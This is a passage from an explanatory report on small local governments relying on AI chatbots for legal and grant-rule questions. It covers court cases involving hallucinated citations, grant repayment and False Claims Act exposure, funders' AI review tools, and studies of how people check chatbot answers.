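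The second statute's definition of "tax representative" excludes people appearing for a local government. Grossman inferred from this that officials could represent their own offices in court. But the definition applies only to proceedings before a county appeals board and a state agency, not to the tax court.

Looking up the citations would have exposed only the invented case. To find the other errors, someone had to read the neighboring subsection and check which proceedings each statute covered. McAdam gave the county until November 17 to appear with a lawyer or explain why it could not get one, and warned that he might dismiss the appeal if it did neither.

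### A research tool built for other states

When Aberdeen, a Mississippi city of about 5,000 people, was sued over unpaid legal fees, both sides filed briefs that cited invented cases. The city's two filings cited four, and the plaintiff's brief cited two. Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi couldn't find any of the six. The lawyers who drafted the filings admitted to using AI without checking the results, Aycock writes in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*.

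The city's lead lawyer practiced mainly in Texas, Louisiana and Florida. She told the judge that her firm's research software was built to cover the places where the firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern, the lawyer said the tool was supposed to cover the whole region. Aycock found that the lawyer had known the software wasn't designed for Mississippi law and had used it anyway. The lawyer had also ignored her firm's written policy requiring her to verify the results.

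All four invented citations were to Mississippi courts, so they looked local. If the software, which lacked that state's law, had returned nothing or cited another state's cases, a careful reader would have noticed. The court didn't explain in its order how the software produced the citations, but a town considering a specialized legal tool has good reason to ask which states it covers and to test it on a question outside them.

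The consequences were heavier than in New Orleans. Aycock canceled the trial set for March 2026. In June, she fined the city's two lawyers $3,500 and $1,000, removed them from the case, and barred the lead lawyer from appearing in the district's courts for two years. She imposed similar penalties on the other side's lawyers. She punished only the lawyers, but Aberdeen lost its trial date and had 60 days to find new counsel.

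### Fake citations and wrong rules

Aberdeen's lead lawyer argued that she had stated the law correctly even though the cited cases were not real. Aycock considered this irrelevant, quoting another judge who had called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck". That is sensible for a court, which must be able to trust what lawyers file. A town following a chatbot's advice has more reason to care whether the rule is right, because following a correct rule would keep it in compliance even if the citation were false.

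An assistant county attorney in Wright County, Minnesota, filed a property tax brief that cited five invented decisions and got a rule wrong. AI had written much of the brief. The judges discovered before the hearing that the decisions were fake. The attorney admitted this and offered real cases that she said supported the same arguments.

In *Delano Crossing 2016, LLC v. County of Wright* (2025), the Minnesota Tax Court rejected a county's motion to win a case without a trial. The county's brief had cited fake cases. It argued, among other things, that the county should win because the taxpayer had missed two procedural deadlines. The brief confused the legal standard for a ruling without a trial with the standard for dismissing a case, and none of the cases the county substituted for the fake ones concerned the kind of ruling it wanted. The court could have rejected the motion as a penalty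 for the fake citations, but it rejected the motion on the merits because the arguments were so clearly wrong. It imposed no fine but referred the lawyer's conduct to a state professional board.

A clerk who replaces a chatbot's wrong section number with a real one could make the same mistake, because the chatbot's description of the rule might still be wrong.

Judges are seeing more of these less obvious errors. A federal appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

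### What judges found and what opponents alleged

The evidence that AI produced a suspicious citation varies from case to case, though news reports often attribute all such citations to AI. Lee, a barrister, warns readers of *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) to distinguish judges' findings from admissions, allegations and possibilities that a court raised. An entry in the tracker does not establish that anyone used AI.

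In Fresno, California, a judge found that a law firm representing the city had cited four nonexistent cases and made seven other improper citations in a court filing. The filing concerned the city's attempt to take business property for a rail-crossing project. The judge considered a $10,000 fine but decided against it in a tentative ruling in April 2026, after the firm had withdrawn the filing and parted with the lawyer who drafted it. The local news site Fresnoland reported that it remains unclear whether AI was involved.

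In 2025, a lawyer for the city of Honolulu tried to prevent a jury trial in a suit over drunk-driving arrests by citing a decision called *Chun*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had brought the suit, found real cases with that name, but none concerned jury trials. It also alleged that the city had misdescribed other, genuine decisions. The lawyer apologized for the *Chun* citations and asked the judge to disregard them. The head of the city's legal office blamed "drafting errors" and denied that AI was involved, Civil Beat reported.

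The judge warned the lawyer but imposed no penalty and did not ask whether he had used AI, according to Civil Beat's *City Lawyer Gets Off With A Scolding For Citing Fake Law*. She said lawyers were citing bad law before AI existed, by pasting in text from cases without checking whether a higher court had overturned those cases.

A Pennsylvania case involved false quotations from real sources. Two school districts had joined parents and state lawmakers in challenging a state commission's definition of "sex" in its discrimination rules. At a hearing in December 2025, a judge went through the errors in their brief, including a quotation that does not appear in the 2010 state supreme court decision it was attributed to. One of their lawyers later said that AI had not drafted the briefs, but it was unclear whether he also meant that AI had not been used for the research. The court had not decided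 what to do as of January 6, 2026, according to Boden's *Judges are identifying suspected AI hallucinations in Pa. court cases*.

In February 2026, a lawyer seeking public records from North Miami asked a judge to penalize the city, alleging that it had cited a nonexistent case, *Kline v. Miami-Dade County*. The lawyer said the cited page belonged to a different *Kline* decision, from another Florida appeals court, that did not support the city's argument. Miami New Times' *Attorney Says North Miami City Lawyers Used AI to Cite Fake Case* reports no ruling on the allegation and no admission by the city.

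The OECD's *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing* summarizes press reports from July 2025 that the authority's lawyers used ChatGPT and cited an invented case while trying to overturn a $24 million jury verdict. AI wrote the summary, so it is weaker evidence than a court order.

None of these local bodies appears to have cited an invented statute or regulation, the error that would most resemble a false grant rule. But two months after apologizing to Aycock, the opposing lawyer in the Aberdeen case filed papers in a Louisiana bankruptcy case that cited nonexistent statutes and cases.

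Models may invent statutes less often than cases, as the three-city study of tenancy and employment law suggests. Briefs may also cite more cases than statutes, or lawyers may catch false statutes before filing because statutes are easier to look up.

### Charlotin's database

The main public record of such cases is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, who started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on legal hallucinations. It had 149 cases that June, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 979 by late January 2026. McKamie (2026), in *LLMs in Municipal Practice*, a paper for Texas city attorneys, put the total above 1,700 in mid-July, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put it at 2,334 on November 23.

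The running total can only rise, but the quarterly counts have fallen. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. The recent counts may still grow because Charlotin continues to find older decisions. He added 150 cases between October 10 and Robert's article, more than the fourth-quarter count.

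Charlotin includes a decision if the court did more than mention AI in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is generally not enough. He excludes fake citations that no court has linked to AI, which are more numerous. He uses separate labels for invented cases, false quotations, misdescribed sources and outdated law.

These rules leave room for judgment. In one suit against the city of Topeka, Kansas, the court did not determine whether the plaintiff's brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin included the case, noting that his citation-checking software had found at least two. A researcher at Stanford CIS (2025) reviewed 117 US entries labeled as lawyers' cases and removed three, a low error rate for a list that one person maintains. One was a duplicate, and the other two involved people representing themselves.

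A case title doesn't reliably show who made the mistake. Topeka was the defendant, as were a Montana county and an Arkansas school district in other January entries in which people without lawyers had cited invented cases. McKamie describes a 2026 appeal involving Athens, Tennessee, in which the lawyers opposing the city had to pay $15,000 each and the other side's legal fees. Counting the titles that contain "City of" or "County" would attribute many errors to governments whose opponents had made them.

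Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI, so these counts don't show whether people without lawyers make more errors per filing.

The database can't be used to calculate an error rate because it lacks both that total and the number of false citations that nobody noticed. It also counts court decisions, so a brief with nine invented cases can be one entry. Charlotin thinks hallucinations are not a major problem in the courts and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right about the courts, which receive millions of filings every year, but his data can't show how often a chatbot is wrong when a town asks it a question.

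### Who does the checking

Outsiders found nearly all of the errors by local governments, and most of those outsiders were judges.

| Local body | Who found the error | Was AI responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Judge | Yes, by admission |
| Tippecanoe County assessor | Judge | Likely, in the judge's view |
| Aberdeen | Judge | Yes, by admission |
| Wright County | Judges | Yes, by admission |
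| Fresno | Judge | Unclear |
| Pennsylvania school districts | Judge | Lawyer denied that AI drafted the briefs |
| Honolulu | Opponent | City denied it |
| North Miami | Opponent | Alleged only |
| Chicago Housing Authority | Not stated in the OECD summary | Yes, according to press reports |

Opponents have a strong incentive to check citations, but they can't always do so. In New Orleans, the city failed to send its motions to the man suing it, and this came to light only at the sanctions hearing. In Indiana, the taxpayer on the other side filed no response. Both errors could easily have gone unnoticed if the judges had not looked up the citations.

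Even a determined opponent may need time or luck to discover that a citation is invented. The ACLU's lawyer in Honolulu looked through printed volumes at the state supreme court's law library before concluding that the *Chun* decision the city cited did not exist. In North Miami, the opposing lawyer became suspicious because the city had misdescribed a case he had worked on.

These checks are possible because a citation in a brief gives a volume and page, so anyone can look it up and find that the page holds a different case. The judge has to decide whether the cited law supports the argument, and the opponent benefits from showing that it doesn't.

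A clerk who asks a chatbot about a purchasing rule usually doesn't file anything in court. A grant officer or auditor may examine the purchase later, but no one is paid to check the town's reading of the rule before the town acts.

A difference in checking can make two equally reliable tools look very different. Suppose lawyers and town clerks each get 1,000 answers from a chatbot, and 50 in each group are wrong. If judges and opponents catch 30 of the lawyers' errors but only one of the clerks' errors is caught, the lawyers will appear from the public record to have had 30 times as many errors. A short list of known grant misreadings is therefore weak evidence that such misreadings are rare.

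The court cases also don't show that hidden errors are common in town halls, and they can't be used to estimate how many there are. Many of a clerk's questions are easier than a lawyer's search for a supporting precedent. A lawyer who has already decided what to argue may also push a chatbot to find support that does not exist.

The court cases give some reason to expect that hidden errors will last longer than those exposed in court. New Orleans began changing its practices within two weeks of the judge's order to explain the citations. A clerk who gets a wrong answer about purchasing may hear no complaint for a year or more, and could meanwhile apply that answer to every purchase under the grant.

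## What happens when a grant rule is misread

When a clerk acts on a chatbot's wrong answer about a grant, the consequences depend mainly on whether the answer was too strict or too generous. Probably nothing happens if it was too strict, but if it was too generous, the town may lose its application, or the federal money for an invoice or a whole contract.

### Two directions of error

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a town that it is ineligible for a $400,000 grant, so the town doesn't apply. If one in four eligible applicants wins, the mistake costs the town an average of $100,000, minus what it would have spent on applying. No document records the loss, because there is no application for the agency to reject or grant spending for auditors to examine.

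The same thing can happen within a grant the town has already won. A town that wrongly believes its award can't cover an engineer's time will pay the engineer from local taxes. An audit is unlikely to catch the mistake, because auditors test whether the costs charged to a grant were allowable and have little reason to look for allowable costs that the town never charged.

When a town reads a rule as more generous than it is, the mistake does leave a record, and it usually costs more the later somebody finds it. An ineligible town that applies loses only some days of staff time, but after an award it can lose more. Many grants work by reimbursement, so the town pays its contractor and then bills the state. If the state refuses the bill, the town has already spent the money. The state may also pay the bill and then ask for the money back two years later.

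### From a questioned cost to a disallowed one

Repayment usually starts when an auditor flags grant spending as a "questioned cost". Under the Uniform Guidance, an auditor can do this because the spending seems to break a law or an award term, because the town lacks the documents to support it, or because no prudent person would have spent the money that way. A town that collected quotes but lost the paperwork can therefore end up with the same finding as a town that never collected them.

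In a single audit, the auditor examines certain grant programs closely and must report known questioned costs of more than $25,000 for any one type of requirement in those programs. The town answers with a corrective action plan, but it can dispute the finding. The eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), the government's online edition of the Uniform Guidance, defines corrective action to include showing that a finding is invalid.

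The funder, not the auditor, decides whether the town has to pay. A questioned cost becomes a disallowed cost only when the federal agency, or the state that passed the money along, determines that it was unallowable. The funder generally has six months from the official acceptance of the audit report to issue this decision, and it must give its reasons and tell the town what to repay or fix.

A town whose federal spending is below the single-audit threshold is exempt from this yearly examination. But the state, the agency or its inspector general can ask to see the records, which the town generally has to keep for three years after its final financial report. A very small town's misreading is probably less likely to be found than a city's, but the town owes just as much if it is.

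### Remedies, appeals and collection

Disallowance is one of several options a funder has when a recipient breaks the rules. Under the eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, the funder can begin with specific conditions, such as extra reports or approval before each payment. If it determines that conditions can't solve the problem, it can hold back payments, disallow all or part of the cost of the activity, suspend or end the award, or refuse the project further money. A federal agency can also start proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards generally, though a state can only recommend such proceedings.

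These powers range widely, and the section doesn't set out which penalty fits which mistake. *Remedies for Noncompliance*, a training page from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, states that a recipient can face the same remedies if it doesn't carry out the actions recommended in its corrective action plan. A town therefore needs to be sure it can deliver a fix before promising it to close a finding.

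The agency must give the recipient a chance to object and have written procedures for appeals, but the procedures differ. An organization that gets a grant directly from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) generally has 30 days to appeal a final disallowance to the department's appeals board. FEMA's disaster program allows 60 days for a first appeal. A town that received its money through a state usually has to start its appeal with the state, under the state's own procedure.

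On appeal, the town can argue that it read the rule correctly, that it has since found the missing documents, or that the price was fair and the agency has discretion to accept it. Explaining how the mistake happened may win some sympathy, but it doesn't make the cost allowable.

If the disallowance stands, the town owes the money to the federal government. If the town doesn't pay within 90 days, the agency can deduct the debt from the town's other grant payments and must charge interest on the overdue amount. The town can't shift the cost to a different federal grant, so it has to use local money.

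### A $240,000 pump station

A hypothetical town of 900 people raises $600,000 a year in property tax. In August 2025 it needs to replace a pump station, and a federal grant passed through the state will pay 80 percent. The clerk asks a chatbot whether the town can simply hire the contractor who installed the old pumps. The chatbot answers that federal rules allow a purchase without competition when one contractor already knows the system.

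The actual rule lets a town skip competition only if the work is available from just one source, or in a few other situations, such as an emergency or when the funder has agreed in writing. Several nearby firms could have built this pump station, but the town hires the old contractor for $240,000, of which the grant pays $192,000 and the town pays $48,000.

The town's other federal projects push it over the audit threshold that year, so it has a single audit, and the auditors discover that the quotes are missing. The town's fiscal year ends on June 30, 2026, and the audit report is due by March 31, 2027. The state then has until about the end of September to decide whether to disallow the contract. If it does, the town has 90 days to pay, so the money could be due as late as about the end of December 2027, about 28 months after the clerk's question.

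How much the town owes depends on the state's decision. The state may find that the price was reasonable and allow the whole cost. It may disallow only the excess. If an engineer estimates that competition would have brought the price down to $205,000, the excess is $35,000, and the town owes the grant's 80 percent share of that, or $28,000. If the state disallows the whole contract, the town owes $192,000.

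The $192,000 repayment is 32 percent of the property tax the town collects in a year. If the state agreed to payments over four years, the town would pay $48,000 a year, or 8 percent of the tax, before interest. The town would still have its pump station but would have paid the full $240,000 for it.

Three hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour would have cost $900. That is worth paying when the possible loss is $192,000, if it lowers the chance of a full disallowance by even half a percentage point. A town can't buy legal advice on every $200 purchase, and most answers about small purchases put far less money at risk.

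### What past audits have cost

Real disallowances can be much larger, especially after disasters, when places with little experience of federal money suddenly receive a lot of it. In 2014 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security recommended that FEMA recover $5.3 million of the $52.1 million it had awarded to the Bay St. Louis-Waveland School District in Mississippi after Hurricane Katrina. The same office recommended recovering $8.0 million of $26.6 million from St. Stanislaus College Preparatory, a Catholic school in Bay St. Louis, and $10.9 million in improper contracting costs from Columbus Regional Hospital in Indiana.

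The school district stood to lose about 10 percent of its award and St. Stanislaus about 30 percent. The inspector general recommended these amounts, and FEMA could decide to recover less. They are also not typical, because inspectors general tend to audit large or risky grants, and most small towns never handle $26 million of federal money. But these cases show that a recipient can do the work, serve its community, and still owe back a large share of the grant because of how it spent the money.

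All three cases happened years before ChatGPT, and no published audit finding since its release appears to attribute a questioned cost to an AI model's advice. Auditors have to state the cause of each finding, so they could name AI advice as a cause. But an auditor who discovers that a town didn't know the purchasing rules will probably write that staff were unfamiliar with the requirement, whether the clerk guessed, copied last year's file or asked a chatbot.

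### When the government's own advice was wrong

A town facing repayment will naturally want to explain that it relied on advice. Lawyers call this argument estoppel, meaning that it would be unfair to let one side go back on its word after the other relied on it. People who got wrong answers from officials and government contractors have taken the argument to the Supreme Court, and they lost in the three best-known cases.

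*Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947) began with two Idaho brothers who wanted to insure their spring wheat. They told the federal insurer's local committee that they had planted most of it on land where winter wheat had failed. The committee assured them that the whole crop was insurable, and the insurer accepted an application that did not mention the replanting. Drought then destroyed the wheat. The insurer refused to pay for the replanted acres because a regulation in the Federal Register excluded them.

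The Court sided with the insurer, 5 to 4. Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion repeated an older line from Justice Holmes, "Men must turn square corners when they deal with the Government." The Court held that publication in the Federal Register made the regulation binding whether or not the brothers had heard of it, and that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded their authority.

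Many town clerks would sympathize with the farmers Justice Robert Jackson described in a dissent. He thought it absurd to suppose that farmers know what is in the Federal Register, since a farmer who tried to read that "voluminous and dull publication" would never get time to plant any crops.

*Heckler v. Community Health Services of Crawford County* (1984) is closer to a grant audit, because the government wanted its money back. A federal job-training program paid some of the salaries at a Pennsylvania nonprofit that provided home health care. The nonprofit asked Travelers, the insurance company that handled its Medicare bills for the government, whether it could also bill Medicare for those salaries. A Travelers manager said yes several times, always orally. The answer was wrong, and the government asked the nonprofit to repay $71,480.

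The nonprofit had already spent the money on expanding its services, but the Court held that it had to repay, partly because it had lost only money that it should never have had. The Court also found it unreasonable for the nonprofit to rely on Travelers' advice. Anyone who takes part in a program like Medicare has a duty to learn the rules on what it can claim, and the nonprofit knew that Travelers only passed along decisions that others made. The Court also gave weight to the advice being oral, because someone who puts an answer in writing has to think about it, and others can then review it.

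*Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) arose from outdated advice. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, wanted to earn extra money driving a school bus. He asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. The office described a test that Congress had changed several years earlier and gave him an old form with the same outdated test. He earned too much under the new test and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993.

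The Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law. An employee's mistake therefore can't authorize a payment that a statute forbids. The majority also argued that if the government had to honor every wrong answer, agencies would protect themselves by giving out less information, and the public would be worse off.

### What these cases suggest about a chatbot

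None of the three decisions concerns AI, so applying them to a chatbot is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If relying on an official's mistake doesn't entitle a town to keep money, relying on a mistake by a private company's software probably doesn't either, since the software has no authority to speak for the government. Otherwise a recipient could change the terms of its grant by trying several models until one produced the reading it wanted.

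*Heckler* probably matters most. A state or federal lawyer would say that the town accepted the award, had a duty to learn its terms, and knew that the chatbot was not the funder. The town might reply that it at least had its answer in writing. But the Court valued written advice because writing makes a responsible person think and lets others check the result, and a chatbot's answer provides neither safeguard.

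A town misled by the funding agency's own chatbot would have a more sympathetic case. But *Merrill* and *Richmond* both involved advice from the government's own people, and there is no obvious reason why advice from its software should change a statute when advice from its employees does not.

The rule has limits. In *Heckler*, the Court declined to say that estoppel can never succeed against the government, though a claim for money that a statute forbids is among the least likely to succeed. Congress can also waive repayment by law. Under the Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster aid, a state or local government doesn't have to return a payment if an approved agreement authorized it, the costs were reasonable and the project achieved its purpose. Some rules also let the funder approve an exception. In the pump station example, written permission from the state to skip competition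 would have satisfied the federal rule. Such permission differs from mistaken advice because the rule gives the person granting it the power to do so.

Repayment doesn't depend on blame. The Merrill brothers and Charles Richmond acted honestly, but that didn't change the result in their cases. Honesty matters much more under the False Claims Act.

### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act penalizes anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for federal money. A private person with inside knowledge can sue in the government's name and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. In a small town, that person could be a former clerk or a contractor who lost a bid.

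The Supreme Court held in *Cook County, Illinois v. United States ex rel. Chandler* (2003) that the False Claims Act applies to local governments. The case arose from a $5 million federal grant to the county's hospital for a study of treatment for pregnant drug addicts. Janet Chandler, who ran the study for an institute affiliated with the hospital, alleged that the hospital had broken the grant's conditions on research with human subjects and had reported "ghost" participants. She said the institute fired her for reporting this, and she sued in 1997. The government chose not to join her suit.

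Before addressing her account, the county argued that it was not a "person" under the Act, because three years earlier the Court had held that whistleblowers can't use the Act to sue states. It also argued that Congress could not have meant to make local taxpayers pay triple damages for wrongs they knew nothing about. All nine justices disagreed. The Court reasoned that local governments handle a lot of federal money and that Congress had raised the damages in 1986 to make the law more useful against fraud. An appeals court soon followed that ruling in *United States v. Hickman County*, a case that the federal government itself had brought against a county and a lower court had dismissed.

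A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A court can reduce the three times to twice if the defendant cooperates. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised the penalty to between roughly $14,300 and $28,600 per claim. If the pump station town had sent in six payment requests, and a court counted the whole $192,000 as the government's loss, the town would owe $576,000 plus penalties. The total would be about $662,000 to $748,000, which is more than the town collects in property tax in a year.

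An honest misreading shouldn't lead to liability under the False Claims Act. In *USA v. C.W. Roen Construction* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained that negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough. The government doesn't have to prove intent to cheat, but it must show that the defendant knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or acted in "reckless disregard" of whether it was true.

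The Supreme Court explained these terms in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). Pharmacies had billed government health programs at what they called their "usual and customary" prices while selling many of the same drugs to customers for less. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it their way. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023) explains, the Court unanimously held that a defendant can have acted knowingly even if its reading of an unclear rule was objectively reasonable, because the test is what the defendant actually believed.

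On this view, reckless disregard covers a defendant who is "conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that a claim is false and submits it anyway. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Supreme Court Holds That False Claims Act Requires Subjective Inquiry* (2023), cites this wording as a reason the decision may turn out better for defendants than early reports suggested. The Court did not decide whether a defendant who was unaware of an obvious risk can also be reckless.

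No court appears to have applied these standards to advice from a chatbot. A clerk who asked a sensible question, got a plausible answer and had no reason to doubt it probably made at most a negligent mistake. If the state's grant officer had already told the clerk that the town needed quotes, and the clerk went with the chatbot because its answer was more convenient, that would look much more like reckless disregard. After the pharmacies' case, showing that the chatbot's reading was reasonable would not help a clerk who did not believe it.

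The case is harder to decide when the clerk never checked anything and never thought about the risk. Chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes, and a plaintiff might argue that this warned the town. But the notice appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it seems weak evidence that anyone was conscious of a substantial risk in one particular answer. A written town policy telling staff to verify such answers would be stronger evidence if the clerk ignored it, as the lawyer in the Aberdeen case ignored her firm's policy.

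The chat log could help either side. It would support the town's claim of good faith if the clerk asked one straightforward question and followed up carefully. But if the clerk asked the same question nine ways and stopped at the first answer that allowed the purchase, the log would suggest that the clerk had doubts.

An innocent mistake can also lead to liability later, because the Act covers a recipient that knowingly keeps money it has an obligation to return. If a town discovers the missing quotes in 2026, before any auditor does, and decides to say nothing, it is in a much worse legal position than when it didn't know.

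### AI errors in applications and reports

Federal reviewers have begun to describe AI errors in the documents they receive, but most public accounts of their comments are second-hand. *Don't Let AI Sink Your Grant* (Mistlebauer, 2026) summarizes a webinar in which officials from two departments spoke. The article gives no counts, and Mistlebauer directs grants work at a consulting firm that sells help with these problems.

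According to this account, Department of Agriculture representatives had seen invented citations, research findings and sources in applications and progress reports. The Department of the Interior complained about progress reports, some clearly AI-generated, that did not match the project or the original application. It sends such reports back. Recipients who kept submitting work that didn't match what they had promised faced suspension or, in the most serious cases, termination.

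The Interior example shows how a harmless-looking use can go wrong. A clerk who asks a chatbot for "a quarterly progress report on our trail project" without supplying the application will get a report on a typical trail project. It might mention volunteer days the town never promised and leave out the two bridges it did promise. The award requires a report on *this* project, so a town that submits the chatbot's version has signed a false statement to the funder, even though the chatbot misread no rule.

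Mistlebauer reports that panelists said applicants are responsible for everything they submit, but none said applicants can't use AI. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, went further in a July 2025 notice. It will not consider applications that AI has substantially developed, and if it detects such use after making an award, it may disallow costs or suspend or end the grant. NIH was concerned about the originality of research proposals, not the accuracy of legal readings, and few town clerks apply to it for grants. But the notice shows that a funder can set its own rule on AI, which applicants also have to look up.

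### The funder's software reads too

Mistlebauer said Interior uses AI to check whether the costs in an applicant's budget are allowable under the Uniform Guidance, to review documents in place of some site visits, and to see whether recipients are delivering what they promised.

FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) plans to collect information on every payment a grantee makes to a vendor, including the invoice or contract behind it, and have an AI tool analyze the spending. HUD sends out about $77 billion a year, and its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, told senators in July that the department doesn't currently know how grantees spend the money. He called a pilot with ten grantees a "great success" and was aiming to launch on September 30, 2026.

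Dennis has said he doesn't want the system to burden grantees, who could choose to send in data daily, monthly or quarterly. A source at HUD told FedScoop that the department had hired a provider to train and help grantees. But a week before the planned launch, none of the dozens of housing organizations and think tanks FedScoop contacted had heard of the tool, and it did not appear in HUD's public AI inventory. Experts worried that small grantees couldn't afford to contest the tool's mistakes.

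A tool like this could help a small town discover a misreading sooner. If someone had questioned the pump station contract at the first $40,000 invoice, $32,000 of grant money would have been at stake instead of $192,000, and the town might still have been able to stop and collect quotes.

False alarms would reduce that benefit. If a town makes 400 grant payments a year and the tool wrongly flags 2 percent of them, the clerk has eight queries to answer. At three hours each, that is 24 hours spent showing that nothing was wrong, a burden that a city with a grants department would hardly notice. HUD has published no error rate, and a pilot with ten grantees, described only as a success, is weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a town with one part-time bookkeeper.

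The town's chatbot and the funder's tool might also make the same mistake, since both may have learned from the same outdated guides. The funder's software might then approve a cost that a human auditor later questions. The software's earlier approval probably wouldn't protect the town under the reasoning of *Heckler* and *Richmond*. This too is inference, and an agency that had approved every invoice for two years might be embarrassed enough to settle for less than the full amount.

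### A funding notice with studies nobody could find

Sometimes the error is in the official document itself. On June 23, 2026, HHS published two funding notices for its teen pregnancy prevention program. The notices required every project to include abstinence education and "body literacy", and cited research in support. Three days later, the department ended nearly all of the program's existing grants. Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington and two nonprofits sued.

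Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on August 19 in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). He wrote that the notices' discussion of body literacy cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" in question. He called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations but did not find that AI had produced them.

According to a declaration that the plaintiffs filed with the court, five of the seven articles cited in the notices could not be found as cited. Two of the five seemed to be entirely invented, and the other three had titles similar to articles in different journals. HealthDay (2026) credited this count to the judge, but his opinion quotes it from the declaration.

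The suspicious citations were a small part of the case. Cooper also concluded that the new policy was probably too vague, contradicted the evidence and ignored what Congress intended the money for. He blocked the policy and the two notices while the lawsuit continues. He did not restore the terminated grants, which Common Dreams put at about $67 million, because it was unclear whether his court or another had the power to do so.

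The standard advice to give the model the official text would not have protected a small office in this case. A chatbot that summarized these notices accurately would have repeated the citations to nonexistent studies, and a clerk who checked the summary against the notice would have found that it matched. Somebody had to look for the cited articles to discover the problem.

An applicant who discovered that the studies might be fictitious would still have had to meet the body literacy requirement, and applications were due on July 23, almost four weeks before the ruling. King County applied for one of the new grants anyway. It proposed a new abstinence-only program for young people who were not sexually active, and told the court that it had done its best to comply with vague priorities.

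Those priorities included a ban on anything that might "normalize" sexual activity among minors, a term that HHS had not defined. Hennepin County could only guess why its curriculum had broken the ban. If asked to define the term, a chatbot could have made up a sensible-sounding definition. The useful answer would have been that the notice didn't define it and that the county should ask HHS in writing.

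The counties lost their grants under a provision that lets an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities, not because they had misread anything. The termination letters cited no misconduct or breach of the grant agreements. The proposed rewrite of the Uniform Guidance would broaden that provision. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would let an agency or a state end or suspend an award whenever it determines that doing so is in its own interest. A town could then follow every rule in its award and still have to find local money to finish the project.

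## Checking an AI's reading in an office without a lawyer

A small town can catch many of an AI's misreadings before it acts on them. No published trial appears to have tested how town clerks check a chatbot's account of a grant rule. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with benefits caseworkers, law students and members of the public, who did much better when they compared an answer with the original text than when they judged whether it seemed right.

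### Judging an answer by how it sounds

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance in California. Thirty-one answered alone and averaged 49 percent correct. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had set these suggestions in advance so that each caseworker's chatbot was right on between 53 and 100 percent of the questions.

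The chatbot's suggestions helped overall. Caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot averaged 76 percent, and even those with the least accurate ones averaged 57 percent. But on the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38 percent of the time when working alone, 73 percent with a correct suggestion, and 18.5 percent with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, although only four of the 35 questions were easy.

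The caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and experience in the job made little difference to their scores. They also turned down good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65 percent.

Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, so the trial measured judgment without checking. Many people may use these tools that way. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit accounts of using AI for a legal problem. Most did not mention any check, though some of those people may have checked without saying so. A minority compared several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting.

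Finding errors in an AI's work may make people check it more carefully. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had repeatedly come across invented citations scored 4.2 out of 5 for checking, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The survey can't show which came first, since students who check more will also find more fakes. Either way, a clerk who has never caught an error may not be checking much, so the lack of known errors is weak evidence that the AI is reliable.

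### Showing the text or explaining the answer

What people check an AI's answers against matters a great deal. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people in the United States to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw three passages from a keyword search, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

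| Material for checking | Average time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 40% |

The estimates of errors caught come from the published averages. If 30 percent of answers are wrong and people catch a share *b* of them, then overall accuracy minus the acceptance rate equals 0.6*b* − 0.3. In the explanation group, accuracy was 0.808 and the acceptance rate was 0.865, so *b* is about 0.4. This group accepted roughly 60 percent of the wrong answers and was as confident as the other participants.

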